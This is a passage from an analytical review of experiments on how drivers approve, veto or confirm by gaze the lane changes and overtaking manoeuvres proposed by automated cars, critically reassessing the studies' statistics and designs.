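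The system repeated the prompt after each failed attempt, and ten drivers approved too early more than once. The 32 drivers made 35 erroneous approvals. They cancelled eight themselves, and the system stopped the other 27. In this experiment the system mostly served as a check on the drivers, although the purpose of requesting approval was to have drivers check what the sensors could not detect.

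The median approval came only about 0.15 seconds later than on the clear road. One driver who needed two interventions admitted that "one clicks too thoughtless on the overtake button". Yet in the clear-road trials, where Walch and colleagues analysed gaze in most detail, drivers looked mainly at the road ahead between prompt and approval, rather than at the touchscreen. Walch and colleagues take this as a sign that the majority acted responsibly. That seems generous, because three quarters of these drivers approved a manoeuvre into oncoming traffic, and someone can look ahead, see mainly the back of another car, and still press yes.

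Walch and colleagues have better evidence for their argument that driver and system complement each other. Drivers cancelled mostly when they had approved with the oncoming car far away, at a median of 170 metres in the hold version and 189 metres in the click version. The system intervened after approvals made with the car closer, at a median of less than 90 metres, where it detected the car quickly. But this arrangement depends on the backup working every time, and the system sometimes intervened late, in the closest case when the oncoming car was 0.47 metres away.

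### Whether holding the button helps

Walch and colleagues recommend the hold button because drivers cancelled sooner with it. After an erroneous approval, the median time to cancel was 120 milliseconds with the hold button and 2,040 milliseconds with the click button. At cancellation, the oncoming car was 164 metres away with the hold button and 92 metres away with the click button. The recommendation makes sense because lifting a finger is quicker than finding a button and tapping it again. One startled driver lifted his finger by reflex and believed he would have thought of tapping again far too late.

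However, these medians come from five cancellations with the hold button and three with the click button, and the 120 milliseconds is suspiciously short, because people usually need longer to react to something they have just seen. Walch and colleagues discarded four other hold cancellations, which came about 150 milliseconds after approval with no oncoming car in sight, because the touchscreen had probably stopped detecting the finger. At least three of the five they kept were just as fast, and some of those may have been the same fault, occurring by chance when a car was coming.

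If so, the hold button's advantage is smaller than it appears from the numbers, and drivers corrected fewer than eight of their own mistakes. In any case, the button helps only after the driver has made the wrong decision. Four of 16 drivers waited for the oncoming car in each version, so there is no sign that holding a button made drivers more careful about approving.

### The car behind

Another vehicle was following throughout, and before pulling out a driver should check that it isn't already overtaking. In the trial with the oncoming car, only six of the 27 drivers with usable eye-tracking data looked in the rear-view mirror before responding, and they looked for 320 to 500 milliseconds.

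Walch and colleagues conclude that the oncoming car made drivers neglect the traffic behind, because the median time spent looking at the mirror fell from 65 milliseconds on the clear road to zero. The two figures are not quite comparable. The clear-road figure averages several trials for each driver, so a single glance in any of them lifts that driver's average above zero, while the oncoming-car figure comes from one trial. Part of the drop could therefore appear even if drivers had not changed their behaviour. The data do show that mirror checks were rare. Skipping them had no consequences in the simulator because the car behind never overtook. An experiment in which it did overtake might have produced a second set of erroneous approvals.

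### How far the result depends on the set-up

Walch and colleagues chose the 18-metre gap because they wanted a poor view and some wrong approvals to study. Several drivers complained about the gap. A car that stayed further back, or moved towards the centre line before asking, would give its driver a much better chance of deciding correctly, so we should not expect 75% of drivers to make this mistake in a car on sale.

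The short gap explains why drivers failed to see the oncoming car, but not why they approved the manoeuvre without being able to see. They knew that the car's sensors were blocked and that it was relying on the driver. Being unable to see past the vehicle ahead is a good reason to wait, and eight drivers waited.

The 12 earlier prompts, all given when the road was clear, are a more serious complication. Participants may have reasonably concluded that the simulated road was always empty when the question appeared, which would have taught them about the experiment rather than about driving. But the sequence also resembles owning a reliable car, which would make good proposals for months, far more than 12. It is therefore hard to say whether the experiment exaggerates or understates the effect of past success.

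Walch and colleagues also raise the possibility that drivers knew the system would save them and kept pressing until it accepted. This could well explain some of the repeated approvals. One woman said she had tried approving and cancelling to see whether anything was coming, and another participant trusted the system substantially more after it had intervened. It explains the first wrong approval less well, because no earlier trial had given the system an oncoming car to avoid. The problem would remain outside the laboratory, since owners who learn that their car checks the lane again after they approve may check less themselves.

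The drivers had little to lose, because they sat in a stationary simulator and a wrong answer only returned them to their lane. The researchers had promised up to two euros extra for doing well at the memory task and nothing for approving carefully. Everyone received the full ten euros in the end. Real danger would surely make some people look more carefully, at least for the first few weeks.

All 32 participants came from the university. They were just under 24 on average and had about six years of driving experience. Older drivers might judge gaps better, or they might find it harder to switch from the screen to the road, but the experiment cannot show which.

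Each driver met only one unexpected oncoming car. Eight of the 32 drivers refused, an unsafe-refusal rate of 25% (95% confidence interval roughly 13% to 42%). Even at the top of that range, most drivers in these conditions would approve. The main uncertainty is whether the result holds in other conditions, and two other experiments from Ulm changed several of them.

### Giving drivers a better look

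Pichen, Figalová and Baumann (2022), in *Should I stay or Should I go?*, tested a "Sneak Peek" function that moved the automated car sideways within its lane so that the driver could look past the vehicle in front before deciding whether to overtake, as people do when they drive themselves. Twenty-seven drivers, with an average age of 25, each came up behind a slow van 18 times on a country road with light oncoming traffic. The car offered to overtake when it was 45 metres behind the van. If the driver ignored the offer, the car followed the van until it turned off at the next junction.

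Drivers used the function to look round the van in 83% of the 486 trials. They used it in 94% of trials when the van was in the centre of the lane and 92% when it was on the left, but in only 64% when it was on the right and they could see past it more easily. They adjusted their use of it to how much they needed it, rather than using it routinely, and informed approval requires this kind of sensitivity to circumstances.

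In a study by Pichen and colleagues, drivers accepted 97.7% of the requests. The researchers count five bad approvals. They call all five "accidents" in their results, but in their discussion they write that an oncoming vehicle either had to slow down or collided with the car. They regard the small number as evidence that drivers acted responsibly.

Drivers made five bad approvals in 486 trials, or about 1%, but the erroneous-approval rate depends on how many of those trials made approval dangerous. An approval rate cannot reveal rubber-stamping for the same reason. If an oncoming car made overtaking unsafe in 200 trials, drivers were wrong in 2.5% of them, but if it did so in only ten, they were wrong in half. The count also omits reckless approvals that turned out well because the road happened to be empty.

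The experiment also compared touchscreen controls with familiar ones. On the touchscreen, drivers moved the car sideways with a slider and approved with a button. With the familiar controls, they used the steering wheel to move sideways and the indicator to approve.

| | Touchscreen | Steering wheel and indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to approve | 14.3 seconds | 6.9 seconds |
| Share of that time looking at the oncoming road | 77% | 97% |
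| Approximate time looking at the oncoming road | 11.0 seconds | 6.7 seconds |

Pichen and colleagues report the times and percentages, and the last row is their product. Drivers using the steering wheel hardly looked away from the road, which is a clear advantage when the situation is changing. But drivers using the touchscreen took so much longer that they probably spent more total time looking at the road. Even so, looking down for a few seconds just before pressing the button could matter more than a long look at the road earlier. The five bad approvals are reported only as a total for both sets of controls, so we can't use them to compare the two.

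Drivers preferred the steering wheel by 19 to four, with four undecided. However, 15 of them would rather have given approval by pressing the touchscreen button. Some said the button was easier to use than the indicator, which already has another function.

### Proposals that broke the rules

*Towards Cooperative Driving* (Walch, Sieber and colleagues, 2016) reports both of the rates needed to judge whether approvals respond to errors. In its experiment, 32 people watched film trailers in a simulated automated car until the car met a broken-down vehicle in its lane. The car slowed from 80 to 40 km/h and suggested either only turning right before the obstacle, or both that and passing it on the left as options. Drivers could always take over instead, and had about 18 seconds in all.

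Each driver went through this 12 times. In four of the trials, a no-entry sign closed the road to the right and none of the car's suggestions was permissible, so the correct response was to take over.

Walch and colleagues write in their abstract that participants "were able to handle every situation safely". They base this claim on the drivers' own ratings, which averaged 5.7 on a seven-point scale. However, ten of the 32 drivers picked a suggestion that broke the traffic rules, and they did so in 19 of the 128 trials where this was possible, or 15%.

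In the 256 trials with permissible proposals, drivers accepted 238 times and took over in the other 18, a refusal rate of 7%. They refused 85% of the bad proposals. These rates give a *d′* of about 2.5, not far below the 2.9 of the hypothetical careful driver. As a group, the drivers were clearly responding to what was wrong with the proposals.

Ten of the 32 drivers made all the errors, choosing an illegal suggestion on 19 of their 40 opportunities. Three of the ten, who made five of the errors, said afterwards that they had trouble interpreting the sign and thought turning right was allowed. They may have checked carefully but misunderstood what they saw. Walch and colleagues suggest that the car should highlight road signs when it asks for help, but a car that can identify the relevant sign could presumably follow it without the driver's help.

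An illegal turn is also not necessarily unsafe. Walch and colleagues point out that the choice could be fatal in real traffic but was not critical in their scenario. Because no vehicle was about to hit anyone, the 15% measures how often drivers missed a rule violation and is weak evidence of how often they would miss a hazard such as a motorcycle.

### Why so many more drivers refused in 2016

In the 2016 experiment with the closed road, drivers rejected 85% of the bad proposals. In the 2019 experiment with the oncoming car, only 25% of drivers rejected the bad proposal. The convenience of accepting can't explain this difference, because refusing was more trouble in 2016, when it meant driving the car by hand, than in 2019, when it meant waiting five seconds.

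| | Closed road (2016) | Oncoming car (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Activity before the prompt | Watching film trailers | A memory task |
| Warning that proposals might be wrong | Yes, that some might break traffic rules | None, though drivers knew the sensors were blocked |
| Bad proposals | 4 of 12 | 1, after 12 good ones |
| Typical time to answer | 10 to 11 seconds | About 2.5 seconds |
| Reward for careful answers | A chance of a voucher, partly for avoiding violations | None |
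| What revealed the problem | A road sign | A moving car, partly hidden by the one ahead |

Almost everything in the table favours the drivers in 2016. They knew that the car might propose something illegal, and it did so in a third of the trials, so checking paid off regularly. Research on rare errors predicts that people will catch more under those conditions. The experiments differ in too many ways to say how much of the gap comes from this and how much from the warning, the time available or the visibility of the sign. (Part of the ten seconds in 2016 also went on listening to the car read its question aloud.)

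The 2019 pattern is more realistic for a car on sale in that a bad proposal arrives without notice after a run of good ones. The 2016 experiment, however, is more realistic in giving drivers ample time and a clear view, which many will have when a car proposes to overtake a lorry on an open motorway.

More recent experiments have left this question open, because the one by Muslim and colleagues (2024) included no unsafe proposals and the one by George and colleagues (2026) included no prompts. A useful next experiment would repeat the oncoming-car trial with a longer following distance and vary only the number of good proposals before it. If drivers refused equally often after three good proposals and after 60, past success would not explain their carelessness.

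A further experiment would also need to vary what the driver can see that the car cannot. In the 2019 experiment, the slow car ahead blocked both the sensors and much of the driver's view, so drivers were least able to check the car's proposal when its sensors were also blocked. In the 2016 experiment, drivers could catch the error because they could plainly see a sign that the car's suggestions did not take into account. The sideways movement in the 2022 experiment also gave drivers some information that the car was not using, and they used the movement most when the van was in the way.

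## Experiments on different ways of asking

The experiments with unsafe proposals differed in too many ways to show how much the prompt itself matters. Other researchers kept the traffic constant and varied whether silence counted as approval, how many presses approval took, which control the driver used, and whether the driver had to press anything at all. Few of them made the car propose anything dangerous, so their results mostly concern how drivers check proposals.

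### Approve or veto

Muslim and colleagues had each of their 40 drivers encounter the same traffic jam in four versions of the car. Two versions could not change lanes by themselves. One slowed down and followed the jam, and the other also advised the driver to take over and overtake by hand. The other two were the approve and veto versions, both with a six-second message. None of the scenarios was safety-critical.

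| | Approve version | Veto version |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who pressed the button | 36, to approve | 15, to cancel |
| Car changed lanes by itself | 36 | 25 |
| Driver changed lanes by hand | 2 | 9 |
| Car stayed behind the jam | 2 | 6 |
| Automatic lane changes without a mirror check | 11 of 36 | 6 of 25 |
| Average time gap to the vehicle in the next lane | 0.47 s | 0.55 s |

Every driver who let the lane change go ahead in the veto version had also approved it when the car asked. So 11 drivers approved the manoeuvre when asked but cancelled it in the veto version, in the same traffic. Nine of the 15 who cancelled then overtook by hand, so they had nothing against changing lanes. They seem to have objected to the deadline, and cancelling for that reason is not evidence that a driver had spotted a danger.

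The veto version let fewer unchecked manoeuvres through, six against 11, contrary to what theory predicts, partly because uneasy drivers cancelled. These were 24% and 31% of the automatic lane changes, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. These drivers were also new to the car and somewhat wary of it, which is when a veto works best. Even so, four of them fell asleep at some point while the car was driving itself, and they could not have vetoed a manoeuvre while asleep.

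Lane changes after approval left an average gap of 0.47 seconds to the vehicle in the next lane, or about eight metres at 60 km/h, compared with 1.12 seconds when drivers changed lanes by hand without any advice from the car. Muslim and colleagues recommend three seconds and describe gaps below one second as potentially critical. The measured gaps don't support the drivers' claim that the approve version let them pick a good moment to press the button. Nobody crashed, and the scenario was harmless by design.

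In pairwise tests, neither trust nor acceptance differed significantly between the approve and veto versions, although the paper's abstract says that drivers trusted and accepted the approve version more. All four designs scored above the midpoint for trust on a scale from 0 to 10. The veto version scored lowest, significantly below the two cars that could not change lanes.

### A second step before the car moves

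If one press is too easy, a designer can ask for two, or make the driver wait. Walch, Baumann and colleagues (2017), in *Touch Screen Maneuver Approval Mechanisms for Highly Automated Vehicles*, tried both. Eighteen people, three of them without a driving licence, played a quiz on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. The car needed help to overtake a slow vehicle, to pass a stationary one, and to join a main road quickly at a T junction. In the overtaking situations the three designs worked like this:

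- With *one tap*, the car gave all its spoken information at once, and a tap on "overtake now" started the manoeuvre.
- With the *confirmation dialog*, the driver first tapped "plan overtaking". The car then reminded them to check the left lane, and a second tap, on "lane free", started the manoeuvre.
- With the *countdown*, the button stayed inactive for between 3.5 and 6 seconds. The car then gave the reminder and accepted a single tap.

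Each person faced each situation once with each design, for a total of 162 trials, or 54 per design. Drivers approved at the wrong moment six times. Two of these errors ended in a head-on collision because the simulated car had no safety functions of its own. In two others, the car finished overtaking just in time, and in the last two, the driver cancelled after approving a merge into traffic. Four of the six errors happened with the one-tap design, two with the countdown and none with the dialog.

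That looks promising for the dialog, but the numbers are very small. If one tap and the dialog were equally prone to error, all four errors would still occur with the same design about 12% of the time. Zero errors in 54 trials is compatible with a true rate of around 5%. As with the five bad approvals in the later "Sneak Peek" experiment, the rate that matters depends on how often approving was dangerous.

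If the advantage is real, the delay and the timely reminder can't fully explain it, because the countdown had both and still produced two errors. Unlike the countdown, the dialog needed two presses, and its last button was labelled "lane free". Drivers may be less willing to tap "lane free" than "overtake now" without looking, because they would be vouching for a fact about the road rather than expressing a wish. An experiment could easily test this by putting "lane free" on a one-tap button.

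None of the six errors came on a driver's first attempt with a design. This would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so it is weak evidence that one success makes people less careful. A second tap could become as automatic as the first, as happens with computer dialogs, but three uses per design are far too few to test this.

### Which control the driver uses

A touchscreen draws drivers' eyes away from the road when they should be checking it. Conduct-by-Wire, an earlier system in which the driver selects manoeuvres and the car performs them, first used a touchscreen on the steering wheel. Walch and colleagues recount that an evaluation found people looked at it longer and more often than at ordinary controls. A later version moved the display up to the driver's line of sight and the input to a touchpad on the armrest.

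Pichen and colleagues found a similar difference between a touchscreen and the steering wheel and indicator in 2022, and followed it up in *Can't Take My Eyes off You* (Pichen, Figalová and Baumann, 2023). According to *Shift the gaze* (Illgner, Miličić and Baumann, 2026), drivers in the later experiment monitored less when they confirmed a lane change on a touchscreen than when they used natural actions, such as steering along with the car. The two results agree, but they come from the same laboratory, and less monitoring does not necessarily lead to more mistakes.

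The indicator stalk is the most familiar control for this purpose. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing* (Madigan, Louw and Merat, 2018), a University of Leeds study, examined what people do when the stalk starts an automatic lane change. This manoeuvre is driver-commanded, since the car proposes nothing. In the study, 29 people made three drives on a simulated motorway. Twelve times per drive, a vehicle doing 50 mph moved into their lane while they were travelling at about 70 mph. In the first arrangement they overtook it by hand, in the second they took back control from the automation to overtake, and in the third they moved the indicator stalk and the car carried out the manoeuvre.

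Drivers took about as long to signal when the car would steer (5.9 seconds after the slow vehicle appeared) as when they were driving themselves (6.0 seconds), so handing over the steering did not make them noticeably hastier. Having to take back control added about a second.

Fewer drivers looked to the right before a lane change when the car did the steering. Goncalves, Louw and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Motor Control Requirements on Drivers' Eye-Gaze Pattern*, analysed eye movements from what is evidently the same group of 29 drivers. They counted any look at the wing mirror, at the next lane or over the shoulder as a look to the right. In roughly the last six seconds before the lane change, 100% of drivers looked there when driving by hand, 90% when they had to take back control, and 86% when the car steered on their command.

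*Using Markov Chains to Understand the Sequence of Drivers' Gaze Transitions*, by Gonçalves, Louw and colleagues, used the same recordings to trace the order in which drivers looked at things. Drivers shifted their gaze from the road ahead to the right less often before an automatic lane change than before a manual one. One of the two papers calls visual attention "quite similar" across the drives, while the other concludes that automation reduces drivers' motivation to scan. Both can be true if most drivers still look once but fewer look again.

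The overtaking lane was always empty, so looking to the right never gave these drivers information they needed. Even so, Goncalves and colleagues detected no decline in rightward looking over the 12 overtaking manoeuvres. They leave open how longer experience would affect the habit of checking, but their result suggests that drivers do not lose it quickly, at least within one session.

Madigan and colleagues write that drivers were instructed to monitor the road while the car changed lanes, but Goncalves and colleagues write that drivers were told they didn't have to. If the second account is right, 86% is a rather good result, but if the first is right, one in seven drivers skipped a required check.

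If passivity dulls awareness, drivers who command a lane change should check better than drivers who approve one. The figures are consistent with this: 14% of commanding drivers in Leeds did not look to the right, while 31% of approving drivers in the experiment by Muslim and colleagues did not check the mirror. But the Leeds measure was easier to meet, because a glance at the lane itself counted, and the approving drivers had only six seconds. Neither group tested both arrangements in the same car, which a proper comparison would require.

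### Asking during a long automated ride

A prompt might also give a driver who is busy with something else a reason to keep some attention on the road between lane changes. *Keeping the driver in the loop through semi-automated or manual lane changes* (Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 85 BMW employees in a simulated Level 3 car. Each made three rides of about 12 minutes, with four lane changes per ride, and could answer trivia questions on a screen along the way.

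On one ride, the car changed lanes by itself and only announced the change. On another, it notified the driver that a lane change was possible and made it only if they put their hands on the wheel and pressed the indicator. The driver had to supervise the car during this driver-confirmed manoeuvre, which the paper calls semi-automated. On the remaining ride, drivers switched off the automation and changed lanes by hand. Near the end of every ride, a vehicle ahead braked hard because of a crash, and the driver had 4.7 seconds to avoid a collision.

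| | Car decides | Driver approves | Driver steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking time on the road and mirrors | 10.5% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Looking time on the quiz | 61.9% | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| Time to start braking in the emergency | 1.81 s | 1.94 s | 1.66 s |
| Time to full braking | 2.96 s | 2.64 s | 2.49 s |
| Variation in steering angle | 14.1° | 9.7° | 10.0° |

Drivers who had been approving lane changes reached full braking sooner and steered more smoothly than those whose car had decided for them, but they were the slowest to begin braking. Dillmann and colleagues suggest that these drivers were unsure what the semi-automated system would do in an emergency. If so, the uncertainty is a side effect of asking for approval, because the driver also has to keep track of the car's level of automation, which switches at each approval.

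The gaze figures cover the stretches between lane changes, so they don't show whether drivers checked the next lane before approving. That lane was always free anyway. The gain in attention was also modest, since drivers who approved lane changes still looked at the quiz more than half the time.

The improvement is hard to attribute to the decision itself, because approval also involved hands on the wheel, a period of supervised driving, a move back to the right-hand lane and a request to switch the automation on again. Changing lanes manually, which involved much the same contact with the controls, had very similar effects on gaze and steering. A driver who taps a screen without touching the wheel may get none of this benefit.

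### Approval without a press

A Level 2 driver who must approve a manoeuvre with a press has to watch the road and then tell the car that they have watched it. Illgner and colleagues wanted to combine these two tasks. In the largest of the experiments on confirmation, with 124 drivers, they compared explicit approval with a car that proceeds once the driver has looked in the right directions.

The drivers spent about 50 minutes on a simulated commute through a small town, along a country road and into a city. The car steered, kept its distance and responded to traffic lights. It required approval at yield signs, at roundabouts, and at traffic lights where it had stopped on red. In the explicit version, drivers approved by pressing the accelerator or a button on the steering wheel. In the attention-based version, the car went when the way was clear and the driver had looked wherever crossing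 traffic might come from. At a roundabout, the driver had to look left and straight ahead, in any order. In both versions, the car stopped at the line if the requirements were not met.

An experimenter, not software, judged the drivers' glances by a fixed protocol and released the car. This is a sensible way to try out an idea before building it, but the experiment did not test how well a real camera-based system would work.

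Illgner and colleagues also varied what the brake did. For some drivers, braking switched the assistance off, as it does in conventional systems. For the others, it slowed the car and left the assistance on. Each driver experienced only one of the four combinations.

The researchers had eye-tracking data for 54 people, all from the groups in which braking left the assistance on, and could use data from 51 for the main comparison. They measured how many were looking along the car's planned path during the four seconds before and the four seconds after approval. On average, 57.7% were doing so in the attention-based version and 44.8% in the explicit version, a significant difference (*p* = 0.014). In both versions, the share rose as the car set off, as it does when people drive themselves, checking for traffic first and then looking where they are going.

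A higher share does not necessarily mean better checking, because a driver looking along the path is not looking at crossing traffic at that moment. Part of the difference may also come from when the measurement started. In the attention-based version, the car could not go until the driver had finished the required glances, so by then the driver had good reason to look ahead. In the explicit version, drivers chose when to press and may have done so while still watching for traffic. The data do not distinguish these careful drivers from those looking at nothing useful.

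Illgner and colleagues also counted how often drivers braked as a precaution, for example when pedestrians stood beside a crossing. Drivers who could brake without losing the assistance did so in 25.3% of these situations, compared with 16.5% for drivers who could not (*p* = 0.003). In the attention-based version alone, the figures were 24.6% and 12.9%.

From this the paper concludes that the attention-based system benefits especially from the gentler brake. The evidence for "especially" is weak, because the test of whether the brake mattered more in one version than in the other was not significant (*p* = 0.31). If the groups were about equal in size, the averages work out to roughly 26% and 20% for the explicit version, a smaller gain in the same direction. It is safer to conclude that drivers brake more when braking has no downside for them, however they approve manoeuvres.

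The simulated car was programmed to make mistakes. In every version, it misread three red lights and one green one and made four steering errors. In the attention-based version, it also pulled out twice when another vehicle had the right of way, once at a roundabout and once at a yield sign, even though the driver had made the required glances. All the drivers intervened. If they hadn't, the simulator would have braked for them.

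These drivers did much better than those who approved overtaking into an oncoming car. But the researchers had told these drivers to be ready to intervene at any time, and the car failed about once every five or six minutes. Trust in the system fell over the drive, and people who have just seen their car misread a red light are unlikely to be complacent at the next roundabout.

The experiment also cannot show whether explicit confirmation stops unsafe manoeuvres, because the two right-of-way failures happened only in the attention-based version, where drivers had to stop a car that was already pulling out. In the pedal version, the car waited at the line until the driver pressed. To test the two versions against each other, the researchers would have needed a car that wrongly presented the roundabout as clear and asked for approval. They could then have compared the share of drivers who pressed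 anyway with the share who failed to brake.

All the participants were BMW employees who had used adaptive cruise control and lane centring before, though none worked on automated functions. Two of the three researchers have BMW affiliations, and the data are confidential. The paper declares no competing interests, but a carmaker has a commercial reason to prefer a method that satisfies calls for confirmation without making customers press anything. An independent group should repeat the work with ordinary drivers.

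### What drivers will put up with

Drivers mostly prefer to do less. In the experiment by Dillmann and colleagues, satisfaction on a scale from −2 to +2 was 1.26 when the car decided, 0.82 when the driver approved and 0.48 when the driver had to steer. In the Leeds study, 60% preferred the car that overtook on command and 37% preferred the one that made them take back control. *Gaze Confirmation for L2 Automated Maneuvers* (2025), an earlier study by Illgner and colleagues, found that drivers preferred a car that carries out manoeuvres when they are attentive, without asking for explicit confirmation.

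But the preference is often mild. In the 2026 experiment, people found the attention-based version slightly more enjoyable than the explicit one (1.29 against 1.03 on the questionnaire's scale), but acceptance and mental workload did not differ. Dillmann's drivers also gave approval by indicator a clearly positive score, though the paper acknowledges that they were rating their employer's product. Walch and colleagues found almost identical workload and usability for one tap, the dialog and the countdown. Fifteen of their 18 participants called one tap the most self-explanatory, but when matching designs to situations, participants most often chose one tap for the T junction and the dialog for overtaking, apparently accepting an extra step where a mistake could cause a head-on crash.

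These ratings come from sessions of an hour or two. A second tap that seems reasonable in that time may irritate owners after hundreds of manoeuvres, and irritated owners can switch the feature off or learn to answer without reading.

Requiring more effort to approve a manoeuvre does not always make drivers check more carefully, because the effort can distract them from the road, as when they have to find a button on a touchscreen. Moving the indicator takes little effort, and most drivers have spent years pairing it with a look in the mirror. A designer who wants drivers to check more carefully might do better to choose a control they already associate with checking than to add another press.

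### What a gaze requirement can verify

Using gaze seems to avoid the trade-off, because looking is the only effort that is useful in itself. How much it protects people depends on the driver's state, for example when the car has overlooked a vehicle with the right of way and is about to pull out.

| The driver | Car that waits for a press | Car that waits for the required glances |
|---|---|---|
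| Is asleep or absorbed in a phone | Waits | Waits |
| Would press without looking | Pulls out | Waits |
| Looks but overlooks the vehicle | Pulls out if the driver presses | Pulls out |
| Looks and sees the vehicle | Waits, because the driver does not press | Pulls out unless the driver brakes |

The gaze requirement works better than a button alone in the second row, because it makes the most careless form of rubber-stamping impossible. It works worse in the last row, where the driver checks properly and sees a danger. That glance also meets the car's condition for starting the manoeuvre, so the driver then has to act to prevent it. Both right-of-way failures in the BMW experiment were of this kind. For an attentive driver, attention-based approval therefore works more like a veto window than a confirmation prompt.

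Illgner and colleagues have a possible remedy, in which the car could wait for the driver's final shift of gaze towards the planned path and treat that as approval. When drivers wanted to proceed, the share looking along the path rose by about 6.5 percentage points per second. At the roundabout where the car pulled out wrongly, that share fell by about 6.6 points per second as drivers looked towards the other vehicle. A driver who has seen the danger would keep watching it, so the car would stay where it was.

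Nobody in the experiment drove such a car. The evidence on unwilling drivers comes from 30 people at one roundabout, who were reacting to a car that was pulling out, so the same shift might not appear early enough to prevent the move. Over the eight seconds, an average of 55.3% of them were looking along the path, barely fewer than when they wanted to go. A single snapshot would therefore reveal very little, and the car would have to track how the gaze changes. The signal can also be missing when it should be there. All 21 drivers with usable data in the explicit version intended to go, but only 16 held their gaze on the path for at least 200 milliseconds within a second of pressing.

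The eye tracker was also imprecise. Its typical error was five degrees, which at 50 metres is more than four metres, wider than a traffic lane. It recorded 12 frames per second, so a 200-millisecond glance lasted two or three frames. Equipment like this can show that a driver turned to the left, but not that they saw the cyclist there. A driver who overlooked the cyclist would look along the path in the same way as one who had found the road clear.

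A car could also require both signals, accepting a button press only after a glance at the relevant mirror. This would keep the advantage of a button for drivers who see a danger, while preventing drivers from approving a manoeuvre without looking. In the experiment by Muslim and colleagues, this rule would have delayed 11 of the 36 approvals until the driver looked in the mirror. Only a longer experiment could show whether the glances would stay useful once drivers had learned how short a glance the car accepts.

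## Evidence on whether attentive drivers understand what the car will do

A driver may see a motorcycle in the mirror and still approve a lane change because they wrongly expect the car to let the motorcycle pass first. Neither a button nor an eye tracker can detect that mistake about what the car will do.

The best evidence that attentive people make such mistakes comes from three test-track experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018). In these, 106 drivers supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for half an hour. In two of the experiments, the car then failed to avoid an object in its lane. Of the 76 drivers who faced this, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

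### A car that did not brake

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) give more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, based on their analysis of video of the same 76 drivers. The test used a Volvo on a rural test road near Gothenburg, with a safety driver in the back seat simulating the automation. The car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic around.

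The drivers knew that the system had limits. Sixteen had read instructions, and the other 60 had received classroom training. The researchers told them to supervise continuously and intervene whenever necessary, and explained that they could steer or brake at any time. The researchers also gave examples of situations that required the driver to intervene, including objects in the lane.

The researchers also reminded drivers to pay attention. When someone looked away for too long or too often, a test leader triggered a message such as "Driver inattention – Keep eyes on road", and added a sound or a red icon if the driver ignored it. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. They got a message after five seconds with their hands off and a message with a sound after ten.

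After 30 minutes, the car came over a crest and the object, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, came into view about 206 metres (11 seconds) ahead. The vehicle in front soon hid it again, then suddenly swerved out of the lane when the object was about 60 metres (three seconds) away. The automated car neither braked nor gave a warning.

| | Hands required on the wheel | Hands optional |
|---|---|---|
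| Hit the inflatable car | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Hit the garbage bag | 4 of 15 | 9 of 31 |
| Hit either object | 9 of 30 (30%) | 12 of 46 (26%) |

The reminders worked as designed. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. In the group that had to hold the wheel, 28 of the 30 drivers had their hands on it well before they reached the object, so at least seven of the nine who crashed in that group were holding the wheel.

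The groups were too small to support Pipkorn and colleagues' firm conclusion that the hands-on-wheel rule made no difference to how drivers responded. The results are compatible with the rule lowering the crash rate by 17 percentage points or raising it by 25. But the rule clearly didn't solve the problem, since nearly a third of the drivers under it crashed.

### Noticing the object but waiting for the car

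Victor and colleagues think the drivers crashed because they expected the car to act. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected this, although they had learned otherwise before the drive. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 drivers who rated their trust in the automation to handle the situation as high, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed.

The timing of their reactions supports this explanation. High-trust and low-trust drivers first looked surprised at about the same time, 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before reaching the object. But low-trust drivers began steering 1.9 seconds before the object, and high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before it. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in that extra 0.8 seconds. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed never steered, and seven never put a hand on the wheel.

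Pipkorn and colleagues suggest a mechanism in which drivers brake or steer when an obstacle they are approaching grows in their view more than they expected. A driver who believes that the car is about to brake will therefore let the obstacle get larger before acting.

Inattention may also explain some of the crashes. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the previous half hour. Just before the object came into view, the drivers who crashed were looking at the road about 70% of the time, compared with 86% for those who avoided it. Among high-trust drivers, those who crashed also seemed to notice the object later, though this difference did not pass the researchers' strict statistical test. Drivers can watch the road in the last few seconds and still lack the understanding they would have gained by watching it for longer.

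Some drivers' minds may also have wandered while their eyes stayed on the road, since monotonous driving encourages this, as *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* notes.

A more physical explanation is that automation separates looking from steering. When people steer, their gaze guides their hands, and *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* suggests that losing this link could make them worse at avoiding obstacles. Drivers might then understand that they have to steer but still do it late. However, the low-trust drivers had gone just as long without steering, and they all avoided the object.

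The drivers' accounts are less reliable than the video. They rated their trust after the event, when anyone who had just hit an inflatable car had a good reason to say they had relied on the automation. Pipkorn and colleagues accept that the link between trust and crashing is only an association. They also write that 74% of the drivers who avoided the object "did expect or were uncertain about" an intervention by the car. The word "not" is probably missing after "did", since nearly half of these drivers had low trust, and most low-trust drivers did not expect the car to act. As printed, the sentence would make expectation a poor explanation of who crashed.

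The test track may also have made drivers bolder. They knew they were in an experiment, with two members of the research team in the back seat, and may have assumed that nobody would let them hit anything dangerous. Drivers hit the garbage bag (28%) about as often as the inflatable car (27%), so thinking a bag wasn't worth swerving for can't explain many of the collisions.

Mistaken expectations about what the car would do still seem the best explanation, mainly because high-trust drivers noticed the object as early as the others and then waited. Poor attention earlier in the drive probably contributed.

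The crash rate does not measure how often drivers would approve an unsafe lane change. On the test track, drivers had to step in without being asked, whereas a car that needs approval stays in its lane if they do nothing. Pipkorn and colleagues would expect a prompt to help, because drivers would start predicting earlier what is about to happen.

But drivers' expectations also affect how they answer a prompt. A driver who thinks the car will wait for the motorcycle has no reason to refuse. The UN rules make that belief partly correct, because the system must check the lane again after the driver approves. The belief is wrong only when the sensors have missed the motorcycle, which is also when the driver's refusal matters.

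### What owners think their cars can do

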